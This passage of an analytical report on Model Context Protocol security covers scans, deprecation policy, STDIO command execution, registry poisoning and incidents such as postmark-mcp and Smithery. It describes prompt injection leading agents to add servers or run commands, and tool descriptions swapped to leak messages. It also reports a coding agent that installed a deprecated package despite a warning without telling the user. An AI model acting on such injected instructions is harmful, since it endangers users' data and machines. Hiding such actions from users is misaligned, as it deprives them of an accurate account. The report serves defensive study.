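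The standard is partly responsible for this flaw. MCP's March 2025 version recommended dynamic registration, in which a service accepts clients it has no record of and so has no ready-made list of legitimate return addresses. Operators can still restrict return addresses, for example to approved patterns, but the standard made this optional, so a developer could follow every mandatory rule and still build a server with the flaw. Zhou and colleagues had to ask the maintainers to make the restrictions a requirement.

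They suggest that developers chose dynamic registration because it was convenient and came with off-the-shelf OAuth software. If so, developers adopted the part of the standard that made connections work and skipped the precautions that should accompany it. This weakens the case for a single protocol, since a shared recommendation can spread a weakness as well as a protection. But a rival protocol might have had the same problem, because dynamic registration is a general OAuth option that its developers could also have chosen.

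The 96.6% applies only to servers the researchers selected for supporting dynamic registration. Servers that advertised it made up 46% of the OAuth servers and 14% of all live servers. The selection also left out servers behind corporate access controls, whose operators may be more careful than most. The test showed only that a server would accept an attacker's registration. In a real attack, the attacker would also have to trick a user into approving the login.

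The maintainers of Model Context Protocol had begun to move away from dynamic registration before the study appeared. They deprecated it in July 2026, and in the release post they promise to remove it in a future version. They now prefer to identify applications by web address. Under this method, an attacker cannot use another application's identifier without controlling its website, and the consent page can show the attacker's own domain, though a convincing domain name could still fool some users.

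### The scans of July 2026

Later scans appear to show a much worse picture. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) ran four scans between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources that included package repositories and lists of website certificates. He confirmed 640 servers, tested 414, and found that 380 of those (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

Padilla's 91.8% doesn't show that security had declined since the Fudan-led study. His scanner counted a server only if it answered an opening message without credentials, so it left out servers that required them from the start. The 91.8% also includes servers protected by keys. By a narrower count from his third scan, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone call their tools without credentials. That is lower than the 40.55% in the earlier study, but the samples differ too much to indicate a trend. Neither study came close to covering every server, since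 Padilla cites an estimate of more than 21,000 reachable MCP servers in May 2026.

Padilla counted 687 tools on these servers that could run commands on the server's computer with no access control. He also reported 68 vulnerabilities to developers, including one in a database tool that would execute an attacker's commands.

Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. Some of the servers may instead have failed to answer in time. In the three days before the third scan, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464 while the list of candidates grew by only 13%, so the scanner's reach probably varied from one run to the next.

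If many servers really last only days, safeguards will spread mainly as new servers replace old ones. A developer who builds a server this week will probably use the current SDK, with whatever protections it has on by default. Updates to older servers will matter less because many of those servers will already be gone.

Hosting companies can also supply a safeguard that a developer has left out. aicentral's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* reports that Microsoft's Azure Functions service rejects an anonymous request to an MCP server and starts the login before the request reaches the developer's code, so the developer doesn't have to write any authorization code. Microsoft can offer this to many different servers because they all follow the same login procedure. But according to Padilla, other hosts such as Vercel and Railway give a server a public address without requiring authentication.

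### Approvals and audit records

In May 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) as guidance for organizations with sensitive systems. It draws on published research and demonstrations and contains no counts of its own, so it can't show how common a weakness is. But it comes from outside the companies that promote MCP, and it covers safeguards that the internet scans did not test.

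Many implementations have no authorization, according to both the scans and the NSA. The NSA adds that those with a login often do not distinguish between permission to read data and permission to change or delete it. Its example is the server that connects agents to GitHub, where developers store code. A user could give the server's tools access to all their repositories, public and private, and a malicious tool could then copy private material into a public one without the user's knowledge.

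The NSA also warns that approvals often fail to cover later changes. A user approves a server when connecting to it, but the server's operator can change what its tools do afterwards without asking again. In one demonstration, researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server presented a harmless tool description at installation, then replaced it after the second use with one that led the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages.

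A host could catch a change of this kind. Padilla's testing software requests a server's list of tools twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a call, and compares the tools' names and a fingerprint of their inputs. A host could also compare the descriptions and ask the user to approve the tools again if anything had changed. This would not detect a change to the code behind a tool if the server's operator left the description alone.

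The NSA found that MCP offers basic guidance on audit logs and leaves the rest to developers, many of whom record little or nothing. The agency recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where possible, a fingerprint of the result.

The main problem with audit logs and later changes is that the specification requires too little. Even if every server updated to the latest version, many agents would still lack an audit trail. Scans that measure how well operators follow MCP's rules will not detect such gaps.

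### How the maintainers retire a feature

Until 2026, MCP had no fixed procedure for removing an unsafe or outdated feature. The maintainers added one feature, which let programs send several messages as a batch, in March 2025 and removed it in June without a warning period. An older way of connecting to remote servers, by contrast, remained deprecated for more than a year with no removal date. Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, set out a common procedure:

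1. A contributor writes a proposal that identifies the feature, gives the reason for dropping it and explains what developers should use instead. The reason can be a better replacement, a security risk that nobody can fix in place, or very low use.
2. A maintainer sponsors the proposal, and the core maintainers decide whether to approve it. The lead maintainers can veto their decision.
3. The feature becomes deprecated when the next version of the specification comes out. It must then remain available for at least twelve months.
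4. Tier 1 SDKs must mark the feature as deprecated in their next release, so that developers see a notice in their programming tools. The SDKs should also display a warning when a program uses it.
5. After the twelve months, the core maintainers can remove the feature from a new version. They can also leave it in place for longer.

At a meeting in March 2026, the maintainers discussed releasing a new version every six months. On that schedule, a feature found to be unsafe just after a release could stay in the specification for about eighteen months, six until the next version and twelve more before removal.

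In an emergency, the maintainers can remove a feature sooner, but no less than 90 days after deprecating it. This requires a published security advisory or evidence of real attacks, and no way to make the feature safe in the meantime. Dynamic client registration would probably not qualify, because operators can restrict the return addresses. Under the usual procedure, the maintainers could remove it in July 2027 at the earliest. No feature in Model Context Protocol's register of deprecated features has completed the process yet.

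Adding a protection is faster. The July 2026 version made the issuer check compulsory for clients on the day it came out. But a client built for the November 2025 version can omit the check and still comply with that version.

A long transition has drawbacks as well as benefits. According to Delimarsky, some of the larger companies that use MCP called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt". A shorter transition would force small teams to rewrite working servers more often, and some might stop updating them.

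A feature removed from the specification can remain in running software. An SDK can keep it for programs that use an earlier version, and a server's operator may do nothing. The project can take away an SDK's Tier 1 rating if its maintainers repeatedly fail to warn developers, but it has no similar power over server operators.

Host developers have more influence. If they blocked connections from the most popular hosts to servers on old versions, operators who wanted to reach those hosts' users would have to update. Convergence on one protocol strengthens this pressure, since the same requirement would apply to most tools. But those users would immediately lose access to every server that had not updated, including harmless ones. Browser makers faced a similar choice after the TLS renegotiation flaw.

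### Abandoned servers that agents keep installing

Some servers will never receive an update because nobody maintains them. The MCP project published a set of reference servers, then archived many of them in May 2025 with a notice that they would get no more security fixes. GitHub now offers its own server in place of the project's old one.

AI coding agents still install the old servers. *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (Zorz, 2026) describes findings from the security company Glow, whose researchers examined transcripts of real coding sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated MCP server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

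The 98% therefore measures where the name came from when this problem occurred, not how often agents choose an abandoned server. Glow did not compare these sessions with ones in which the agent picked a maintained server. The problem occurred in coding tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

The researchers found four serious flaws in the abandoned servers. The worst was in a server that lets an agent control a web browser through a program called Puppeteer. A malicious instruction on a web page could make the agent use the server to run any command on the user's computer. The approval the user had given only for web browsing would also cover the command. Glow knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

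When Glow reported it, the maintainers closed the report because the server was archived. They said they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm, the repository for JavaScript software. This would produce a warning but would not stop the installation. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received a deprecation warning, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

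The deprecated packages have been downloaded from npm more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, or roughly a million times a month. MCP's SDKs are downloaded far more often, over 400 million times a month, and repeated downloads by the same users inflate both figures. Still, five of the deprecated packages were among the hundred most popular MCP packages on npm.

Attackers have noticed the demand. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a malicious npm package called `mcp-server-github`. Its name matches that of the project's old GitHub server, `@modelcontextprotocol/server-github`, except that `mcp-` replaces the project's prefix. When installed, the malicious package sent out details such as the computer's name and the folder in use. An agent that gets the old name slightly wrong could install this package instead.

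These findings count against the claim that a single project can repair a flaw for everyone. The MCP project wrote the vulnerable reference servers and is in the best position to fix them, but it has stopped fixing them. Its maintainers cannot maintain every old example forever, and they did warn people that support had ended. But they wrote the warning for human readers, and agents that rely on remembered package names may never see it.

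Glow researcher Nadav Claude Cohen told Zorz that the makers of coding tools could refuse to install deprecated servers. This would protect only the users of those tools. Retraining the models with newer package names would be expensive. Only a fix from the packages' owners would protect people who keep using the old servers, and only if they installed the corrected version.

### Measurements that would answer the question

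Repeated scans that group servers by protocol version would show whether updates to the standard make servers safer. Older MCP servers include their version in the reply to the opening message, so researchers who use that message to find servers can record the version at the same time. Jaiswal explains that the July 2026 version no longer begins with this exchange. Without a new method, scans will miss servers that support only the newest version and make MCP look less safe than it is.

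Comparing servers on old and new versions could overstate the benefit of the new rules, because operators who update promptly are probably more careful in other ways. Researchers could reduce this bias by testing the same servers before and after they update. They could also check whether the flaws that a new version addresses become rarer while unrelated flaws stay about as common. Counts of tool calls would help too, because one neglected server with a million users matters more than a thousand unused demonstrations.

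Comparing MCP servers with private integrations is harder, because private integrations have no common message to search for. MCP servers all answer the same opening message, so researchers and attackers can find thousands of them with one script. The closest counterpart is Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, which examined plugins for Microsoft's Copilot that connected AI agents to company data before MCP was common. Okta concluded that most of the methods these plugins used to authenticate between machines were unsuitable for live systems, which suggests that private integrations had similar weaknesses. But Okta sells login software, and it assessed authentication methods, whereas the Fudan-led team tested individual servers. A fairer comparison would apply the same tests to MCP and private connections at companies that use both.

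The earlier probability model shows roughly how much further repairs would have to reach under a single protocol for it to do as well as five. With a 10% yearly chance of a serious flaw in each protocol, expected damage was 0.100 for one protocol and 0.028 for five. One protocol would match five if the share of its servers left unrepaired were no more than √(0.028/0.100), or about 53%, of the share left unrepaired under five. This assumes that repairs reach some servers before an attacker does, and that damage still grows with the square of the share of agents affected. If 60% of servers were left unrepaired under five protocols, for example, at most 32% could be left unrepaired under one.

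## How far does one flaw in shared code or design spread?

In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that products built on MCP's official SDKs could let outsiders run commands on other people's computers. Its report, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, traced the problem to a decision by Anthropic and called for a single repair at the source. Anthropic replied that the software was working as intended. If OX is right, this is the kind of flaw the monoculture argument is about.

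### How a host starts a local server

A host and a local server exchange messages over STDIO, the standard text input and output that every program has. The server must be running first, so the host starts it:

1. A configuration file names a program and the arguments to give it, for example Python and the file `myapp.py`.
2. The host passes both to the SDK.
3. The SDK asks the operating system to run the program, often with the same privileges as the host.
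4. The client sends its opening message. If the program answers as an MCP server, the connection is ready. If not, the client reports an error.

The program has already run by step 4, so if the configuration names a command that deletes files, the files are gone before the error appears. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* demonstrates this with the Python SDK and reports the same behaviour in the other languages.

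The design does no harm when the computer's owner writes the configuration, since the owner could run the same command anyway. It becomes dangerous when a product lets other people influence the configuration. Many web products have a settings page where users can add an MCP server. If the product accepts a STDIO server there, the command a user enters runs on the company's machine.

Some developers had seen the danger, but their safeguards failed. Letta AI, a platform for building agents, offered only remote connections on its settings page, but its backend still accepted requests for local ones. Flowise and Upsonic allowed only a few approved programs to run. OX bypassed both restrictions by giving an approved program arguments that made it run something else. In the code editor Windsurf, hidden instructions on a web page could lead the agent to add a server to its own configuration, and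 the editor then started that server without asking the user.

OX had to study how each platform handled its configuration before it could run a command there. Slammer had used the same attack on unpatched Windows machines, but no single attack worked on all of these platforms. Still, because the platforms shared a design, OX knew where to look. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first noticed the problem in the product GPT Researcher, then suspected a library from the company LangChain, and finally traced it to Anthropic's code.

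### Downloads, reachable servers and confirmed flaws

OX sells products that detect this flaw, so it gains from a large estimate. Its headline figures are more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly reachable servers, up to 200,000 vulnerable servers and ten CVEs (entries in a public list of security flaws).

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes his own security gateway, gives the main parts of the download figure: 73 million for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. LiteLLM gives applications one address for many language models, and FastMCP is a framework for building MCP software. Both depend on the SDK, so one installation can count twice. The total is also hard to place in time. The MCP project reported over a billion downloads of the Python SDK three months later, which suggests that the 73 million covers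 only part of its history. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a summary sheet, has 150 million in its title and 50 million in its text.

Even an exact download count would not measure exposure, because an attacker needs a path from something they control to the function that starts the program. Penligent, another security vendor, considers that path the danger, rather than STDIO. An assistant that starts only the servers its owner chose adds to the download count but gives outsiders no such path.

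The figure of 7,000 is better sourced: flyingpenguin reports that OX found 7,374 servers through the search engine Shodan. The post calls them vulnerable, but OX's own summary makes the weaker claim that they are publicly accessible. To confirm the flaw on each one, OX would have had to run commands on thousands of strangers' computers. OX has better evidence for LangFlow, an automation tool owned by IBM. It counted more than 915 public installations, judged every version vulnerable and found that an attacker did not need to log in.

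OX's summary gives no method for its estimate of 200,000 vulnerable servers. The estimate implies about 26 more for each one found on Shodan. Some of these could be behind company firewalls, where they would be harder for outsiders to reach.

The confirmed flaws are the strongest part of the case. OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms. The summary's table lists ten CVEs but mistakenly gives two products the same number. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* gives each its own number and adds two more CVEs, for a total of twelve. It also lists five CVEs that other researchers had reported as isolated problems in 2025 and 2026, and that OX traces to the same cause. Coincidence is unlikely to explain the same weakness in seventeen products from largely unrelated developers.

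These lists contain only products that failed. Without knowing how many products OX examined and found safe, we can't tell what share of developers make this mistake.

### Expected behaviour or a flaw

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin. Anthropic's position is known through the replies that OX passed on. In one, Anthropic called the design "a secure default". In another, which ITPro quotes, it said this was not a valid vulnerability because an attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change".

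The argument that the user gave permission applies to a code editor that asks before it changes its configuration. OX says that Cursor, Claude Code and several similar tools do ask, although the user may approve the change without knowing what it contains. The argument does not apply to a web product whose settings page accepts a stranger's command, because the stranger is then the user. Only one of the ten CVEs in OX's summary concerns a code editor, Windsurf, which did not ask for permission.

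Anthropic's better argument is that installing a local server means running its author's code. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server already has full use of the computer "by virtue of being run", and that the STDIO transport is not a sandbox. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO similarly argued that STDIO is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm. LangChain, FastMCP and Cursor also told OX that the behaviour was by design or that application developers were responsible for checking their inputs.

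OX answered that developers are not security engineers, and tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to discover the danger alone. Supporters of a single protocol make the same argument about MCP's authorization rules. Anthropic's reply leaves each developer to deal with the problem, so on this point MCP does not deliver the benefit its supporters claim.

### Would one change have protected everyone?

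According to OX, Anthropic could have put a safeguard in the official SDKs that would "instantly propagate protection to every downstream library and project". OX proposed three changes to how servers start, along with signed descriptions for servers in marketplaces.

One proposal was a list of approved commands, but OX bypassed the lists that Flowise and Upsonic had. A list that also covered arguments would be safer, but legitimate servers need many different arguments.

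OX also proposed that the SDK start only servers described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance. An outsider could then choose a server from the product's selection but not write a command. This would suit a product with a fixed set of tools. If customers are meant to bring their own servers, the developer has to let them add manifests too, and must again decide whose manifests to trust.

The mildest proposal was for the SDK to refuse to start a command built from outside input unless the developer turns on a setting whose name warns of the danger. Some developers would turn it on just to get their product working, but others would learn of a risk that they had never considered and that the current function does not flag.

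These changes would have taken time to work, because ten SDK teams would have had to make them and product developers would then have had to update, perhaps after rewriting code that the new rule had broken. In Majeed and colleagues' sample, nearly a fifth of applications had their own client code and would not have benefited from a change to the SDKs. Still, adding a warning to ten libraries would have been much less work than the more than thirty separate disclosures that OX made instead.

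### Patches in the products, a caution in the documents

OX's table from April lists three of the ten products as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT). Upsonic's developers had added a warning, and for the other six, the table records only that OX had reported the flaw. Some developers may have released fixes since.

"Patched" also means different things for different products. LiteLLM's developers fixed their software in version 1.83.7. DocsGPT's developers repaired their own website, but the advisory still lists the latest version of the open-source program as vulnerable, so people who ran their own copies remained exposed. Letta AI's entry shows the same split. For Bisheng, the advisory contradicts the table by listing all versions as affected, with a note that this will be updated.

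Repair depended on whether each team responded to reports of the flaw. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and tried several ways of reaching the maintainers, who first acknowledged it directly 66 days later, on 18 March.

Flaws in two shared components can also combine, as they did in LiteLLM. *LiteLLM vulnerability* describes what appears to be the flaw that OX reported, which let anyone with an ordinary key to the gateway make it run a command. That flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai then combined it with a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM is built on, and the combined attack scored 10 because it needed no key.

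Anthropic responded by changing its documentation. According to ITPro, the company's updated security policy advises caution with STDIO adapters and makes developers responsible for securing their own code. flyingpenguin noted at the time of OX's report that the code had not changed. *MCP stdio code execution risk*, an undated post by the security firm Cantina, quotes code from a Python SDK that accepts any program name and list of arguments.

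The MCP project has, however, added protection in hosts. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server* pointed out that the specification did not address clients that install a local server with one click and run its command without showing it to the user. The project's guidance now requires an approval step, which helps a person who installs a disguised server on a laptop, but not a company whose settings page accepts commands from visitors.

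The Model Context Protocol project could still adopt a stricter rule. Its security group lists the isolation of STDIO servers and common security defaults for the SDKs among the subjects it shares with other groups in the project. A change to the specification would take months. The specification now has two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027, and new proposals are normally not accepted in the last two and a half months before a release. A proposal that was not ready by mid-January would wait for the following release on 28 September. Critical security fixes can be added after the cutoff if the core maintainers vote for them. A warning in the SDKs would not have to wait for a change to the specification.

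### MCP Inspector and mcp-remote

Two earlier flaws were in popular components that the specification does not require. One, CVE-2025-49596, was in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers. A developer uses Inspector in a browser, while a second program on the same computer starts the server being tested. Before version 0.14.1, the second program did not check who sent it requests, so a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could make it run a command. The maintainers fixed the flaw in June 2025, about two months after researchers reported it, by requiring a secret token with each request.

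Inspector's flaw could harm only people who ran the tool, mostly developers. But a developer's computer often holds the passwords to many other systems, so the number of users understates what an attacker could gain.

OX counts this flaw among those with the same cause as the one it reported. If that is right, it strongly supports OX's case, because the project that designed STDIO made the same mistake in its own tool. The case also shows that repairing one product can be enough, since Inspector still starts local servers, as a testing tool must, but no longer does so for unauthorised users.

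The component mcp-remote lets a host that can only start local servers reach a remote one. When a server requires a login, it gives the client the address of a login page. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* explains that versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed this address to the operating system in a way that could run it as a command. A user who connected to a malicious server could lose control of their computer. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw in June 2025.

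This flaw, CVE-2025-6514, scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity. According to AI Shield Daily (2026), it threatened users of Claude Desktop and teams that followed the official MCP guides of Cloudflare, Hugging Face and Auth0. Such guides can lead many companies to install a small package without their staff considering whether to trust it. Independent implementations would have helped here, because a separately written client need not have had the flaw. The specification has servers send clients the address for logging in, but it does not require clients to treat that address as a command.

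In both cases one team could write the fix and publish it in a single release. Users then had to install it, and the release date does not show how many did.

### A check with the same right answer everywhere

By contrast, the maintainers responded to the authorization-server mix-up by making the issuer check compulsory for clients in July 2026. Developers could get the check by updating a Tier 1 SDK.

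They could do this because every client, whether it belongs to a bank or a hobbyist, should stop when the issuers differ.

There is no such answer for a command that starts a server. A laptop's owner can reasonably ask to run a program, but the same request from a visitor to a website is an attack. The SDK receives the same text in both cases, with nothing to show who wrote it. The product's developer knows where the text comes from, so part of the responsibility has to stay with the developer, as Anthropic says. The maintainers could still make the dangerous use harder to choose by accident.

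Fixing a shared protocol still leaves older software exposed. After dynamic client registration was deprecated in the Model Context Protocol, the protocol's documentation warned that the confused deputy attack associated with that feature still applied to some proxies.

Between these two extremes are mistakes that several SDKs share. The project's policy says that many MCP vulnerabilities stem from patterns that multiple SDKs implement in the same way. A team that receives a report has to find out which other SDKs are affected, so that the teams can publish their repairs together and attackers cannot learn from one repair how to attack the rest. This makes repairing ten code bases a little more like repairing one, but the slowest team can hold up the others.

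### An ordering of reach

These cases suggest an order, from the flaws that can affect the most agents to those that can affect the fewest.

| Where the flaw is | Example | Who can be affected | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The issuer check when it was still optional | Users of any client that follows the rules but omits the check | Maintainers, SDK teams and client developers |
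| Official SDK | A check missing from the Python SDK | Users of programs built on that SDK | One SDK team, then the developers who use its library |
| Popular component | The login address in mcp-remote | People who run that component | The component's developers, then its users |
| Single server | The customer database that required no login | The operator, and the people in the data | The operator |

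The STDIO case spans more than one row. The ability to start a program is part of MCP's design and present in all ten SDKs, which would put the case in the top row. But using that ability dangerously is a mistake in individual products, so each confirmed flaw belongs in one of the lower rows. OX's largest figures measure how widely developers share the design, and its CVEs cover the mistakes.

Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* goes further than OX and attributes more than 40 CVEs across MCP's official SDKs to design decisions, though it counts four official SDKs when there are ten. Sun and colleagues' comparison also casts doubt on that explanation, since most of the gaps they found were in only one of the two SDKs they tested. A decision common to all SDKs would have produced more overlap.

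The order gives the maximum spread of a flaw. The actual spread also depends on how many products use the faulty feature in a way that an attacker can reach. If an SDK is in a million installations and 1% of them let outsiders influence the faulty function, the flaw exposes 10,000 installations. A flaw in a component with 50,000 installations exposes five times as many if every installation is open to attack. For the same reason, a careless mistake in a popular hosted server can do more damage than a flaw in a little-used SDK.

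### One shared flaw against many separate ones

Without MCP, developers would still have had to write code that starts local tools, and some would have made the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 products start tools through a shared function, and the developers of 100 of them leave it open to outsiders. If the same developers had each written their own function and been equally careless, 100 products would still have been vulnerable.

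Flaws that come from a shared design would cost less to find than unrelated ones. Suppose it costs $50,000 to discover a flaw from scratch and $1,000 to adapt a known one to another product. An attacker would then spend about $150,000 to reach 100 products with the shared design, and $5 million to reach 100 products with unrelated flaws. Defenders would save money in the same way, since a researcher who knows the pattern can warn 100 developers for little more than the cost of warning one.

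Sharing therefore helps only if repairs arrive before attacks. In OX's case, defenders had a head start of about three months, but seven of the ten products in OX's table still had no repair marked when it published, and anyone could then learn where to look. If the SDKs had contained a safe default, fewer products would have needed their own repair.

OX's evidence consists of its own tests, so it cannot show how much harm the flaw caused. An estimate would need records of real break-ins, including the number of systems affected, the damage done and the hours developers and customers spent on repairs. Researchers would also have to compare shared flaws with separate ones of similar severity. A shared flaw is more likely to make the news, so a comparison based on press reports would miss much of the harm from small, unrelated incidents.

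Testing a random sample of products that start local tools would be more practical. Some would use MCP and others their own methods, and the researchers would record how many in each group let an outsider choose the command and how many did not. They could then report every flaw on the same day and check each month which products had been repaired and how many installations had received the repair. If MCP products had the flaw about as often as the others but were repaired sooner, the shared design would have saved work overall. If they had the flaw more often and took just as long to repair, OX's charge that the SDK itself spreads the mistake would have much better support.

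## Registries as a shared point of compromise

The flaws described so far came from mistakes by honest developers. Users can also install a malicious server, and they often find servers through a registry. One registry may list thousands of servers, so a weakness in how its operators check them can affect agents that share no other software.

### From publisher to agent

The MCP project runs its own catalogue, the official MCP Registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* gives the example of a weather server, which would reach an agent roughly as follows:

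1. The author uploads the program to a package registry, a general store of software such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. The package's name is `weather-mcp`.
2. The author submits an entry to the MCP Registry. It contains the server's name and version, the location of the package and the instructions for starting it. For a remote server, the entry gives a web address instead.
3. The registry's software checks that the author controls the name. A name that starts with `io.github.` and a username requires control of that GitHub account, and one that starts with `com.example` requires control of that domain. Joshua Berkowitz describes a further check that the package belongs to the same author, for which an npm package must contain the server's registered name.
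4. Other catalogues copy the entry, typically about once an hour. They can add user ratings or security checks of their own.
5. A person or an agent picks the server from one of these catalogues, and the host saves the command or address in its configuration.
6. The author publishes a new version. If the saved command asks for the latest version, `npx`, a common tool for running npm packages, downloads it the next time the host starts the server. The operator of a remote server can change the program without users installing anything.

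A malicious author can get a server listed at step 2, or a server that people already trust can turn malicious at step 6. An attacker can also take over the registry itself. Having more registries helps only against registry takeovers.

| Failure | Who is exposed | Would more registries limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious entry | People who choose that entry | Not much, if the attacker can submit it to all of them |
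| Trusted entry that changes | Existing users who receive the update, and new users | Not much, if all the registries point to the same package |
| Compromised registry | Everyone who installs through the registry or uses a server it hosts | Yes, unless the other registries copy its entries |

### What the official registry leaves to others

The official registry stores descriptions of servers, not their code, and does not scan for malware. Its maintainers leave scanning to package registries such as npm and to the catalogues that copy its entries. In 2025 the security company Socket quoted a registry maintainer, Antanavicius, as saying that source-code scanning and measures against tool poisoning would have to wait for later versions.

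The name check stops a stranger from publishing under a company's domain, but it does not stop people from publishing malware under their own names. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that users may take a listing as proof that someone has vetted the server, when the server is no more trustworthy than any other community package.

Under the moderation policy of the official Model Context Protocol registry, the maintainers remove malware, spam and broken servers, but keep servers with security vulnerabilities. They want the registry to stay open and expect other catalogues to be more selective, so they tell host developers in the documentation to use those catalogues instead of connecting to the registry directly. Any protection users get beyond the name check therefore depends on which catalogue their host uses.

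### Getting a malicious server listed

OX Security submitted a trial entry to 11 MCP registries to see whether a malicious server could get in, and reports that nine accepted it. An attacker could probably have got into most of these registries with little more work than getting into one. Splitting users among 11 registries offers little protection if nine of them have the same gap.

The test shows that an attacker could get a server listed, but not that anyone would have installed it. Counting registries also gives a small directory the same weight as one with 20,000 servers.

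Searches of real catalogues have found few openly malicious descriptions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, analysed all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, scanned source code for 14,353 of them, and found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model. The scanner looked for known patterns of wording, so it could have missed disguised instructions. It read the code on GitHub, which can differ from the program an author uploads to npm.

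Attackers can also bypass the MCP registries. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that, like the fake GitHub server on npm, imitated an official MCP server, in this case for the Postgres database. The package did its harm when installed, before any agent had called a tool. A name check in an MCP registry does not protect a person or agent who installs directly from npm.

### The postmark-mcp package

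The first known malicious MCP server in real use also came through npm. Postmark, which sends email for other companies, had published an MCP server on GitHub. The company says it had not published one on npm, so the name `postmark-mcp` was free there. A developer with no connection to Postmark copied the server's code and uploaded it under that name.

The security company Koi found that the first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the developer's address. These emails could include password resets and invoices. An agent that used the tool would see only that it had sent the message successfully.

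Koi put the package's downloads at 1,500 a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the developer would have received 3,000 to 15,000 copies daily. Koi, which sells a product that detects such packages, called this estimate a guess. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. That is about eight days of downloads at Koi's weekly rate, and some were of harmless versions. Probably fewer companies used the package routinely than Koi's account suggests.

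The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but the copies already on users' computers kept sending emails to him. Each user had to learn of the problem and remove the package.

The official registry's name check would have protected users only partly. The developer could not have used Postmark's domain in the server's name, but he could have listed `postmark-mcp` under his own GitHub username. A user who looked only at the last part of the name might not have noticed that the server wasn't Postmark's.

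The attack did not depend on any feature of MCP. The same line in a package for another agent protocol, or in an ordinary email library, would have copied the same messages.

### How often listed servers change

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that the official registry listed in more than one version. Just over half had changes to their description, packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had at least one change that Kraishan calls silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the server's identifiers did not.

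Most of these servers had only rewritten their descriptions. The more serious change is a remote server moving to a different host, which 370 servers (4.2%) had done. Kraishan assumes that most of these moves were routine, but nothing in the registry distinguishes a company changing its hosting provider from an attacker redirecting its users. A host application that saved the old address would keep using it, so the risk is mainly to new users and to applications that look up the address again.

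Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a user's review at installation is typically out of date the same day. But developers often correct an entry just after publishing it, when few people have installed the server, so the median is weak evidence of how soon a typical user's approval goes out of date.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's scanner. This may simply be because careless developers are more likely both to change entries and to write insecure code. Also, only 56% of the warnings that Kraishan checked by hand were correct. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed registry descriptions for 89 days, found that rechecking only the servers that change often misses too many changes. It recommends tying each approval to the exact text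 that the user or company reviewed, and periodically checking all servers, including those that change less often.

### The flaw at Smithery

Smithery is a registry that also runs many of the servers it lists. In June 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that anyone who submitted a server could take control of the others:

1. An author gives Smithery a GitHub repository with a settings file, which names the folder that Smithery should build the server from.
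2. Smithery's software did not check that this folder was inside the repository. GitGuardian's file named the folder above it, which was the home directory of the account that built the servers.
3. The build process copied this directory, and GitGuardian's build instructions sent its contents to an outside address. One file held a credential for Fly.io, the company on whose machines Smithery ran its servers.
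4. Smithery needed the credential only to store packaged programs, but it also allowed whoever held it to run commands on the machines.

The credential gave access to 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. GitGuardian recorded the traffic to one server and found an API key that a client had sent. An attacker could have collected keys from the other servers in the same way, or changed the results the servers returned to agents.

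GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential the next day and completed the repair on 15 June, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. The case supports both sides of the argument about concentration, because a single mistake exposed thousands of servers but Smithery could repair it in two days without any user installing anything. If an attacker had stolen API keys, the repair would not have cancelled them. Most of the servers used long-lived keys instead of OAuth, so each customer would have had to replace theirs.

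An attacker who took over the official registry would gain less than this, because the registry stores neither code nor users' keys. But the attacker could still change what a server's name points to, and other catalogues might copy the change within an hour.

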